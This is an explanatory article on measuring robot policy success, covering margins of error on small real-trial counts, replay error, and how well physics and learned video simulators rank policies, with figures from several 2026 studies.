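Real trials are slow, so most studies run few of them. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports that a flexible robot arm grasped objects in 73 of 100 simulated trials and 16 of 21 real ones (76%). The margin of error on the real figure is about 18 points, so the arm's true success rate might be considerably lower or higher than the simulated rate.

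Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. If both succeed about 80% of the time in n independent trials each, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The margin of error in comparing the two policies is 25 points with 20 trials per policy and 16 points with 50. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 490 trials per policy. The developer can narrow the margin by testing both policies from the same starting positions and alternating between them, so that a weakening battery or changing daylight affects both equally.

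These margins describe one trained policy, so a claim about a training method also needs several random seeds.

Before running new trials, the developer can use old recordings to calculate the replay error, which is how far the simulated states depart from the real ones when the simulator runs the robot's recorded commands. A large error is a clear warning that the simulator is inaccurate. Even if the error is small, the simulator has been checked only on the recorded movements, and a new policy may move the robot differently.

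### Ranking policies in simulation

A simulator that gives the wrong success rates can still be useful if the better of two policies also scores higher in simulation. Researchers usually measure this with the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates across several policies. The correlation is 1 if the points on a plot of real against simulated rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if every simulated rate is too high.

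Correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the best policies in the wrong order. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator misorders relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. The result is 0 for a perfect ranking and larger when the simulator misorders policies whose real scores are far apart.

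Developers increasingly rank policies in learned video simulators. These world models generate camera images, so nobody has to build a physical model of the scene. The policy acts on the generated images, and a vision-language model often judges whether it succeeded. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared such a simulator with a leaderboard of real robot trials and found a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. The evaluation took 100 hours of GPU time. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations with a real robot on four tasks, though scores were slightly higher in the simulator. Its starting positions came from the simulator's training distribution, which made the test easier.

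Learned simulators vary widely in quality. *BWM* (2026) gives correlations from 0.48 to 0.99 for six of them, with a physics simulator in place of the real world. The comparison used only five policies, so even the correlation of 0.86 for one simulator has a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.99.

*PrimeSim* (2026) shows how a good correlation can still lead to the wrong choice. Its own learned simulator ranked eight policies in the same order as a physics simulator. Another learned simulator had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the strongest policies:

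| Success in the physics simulator | Success in the weaker learned simulator |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

A developer who used it to choose among these three would have ranked the best policy last.

The agreement also depends on which policies the researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a learned simulator may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. The risk is greatest for a policy trained in that simulator. Developers should therefore rank policies in a simulator not used to train them, and use the ranking only to choose which few to test on the robot.
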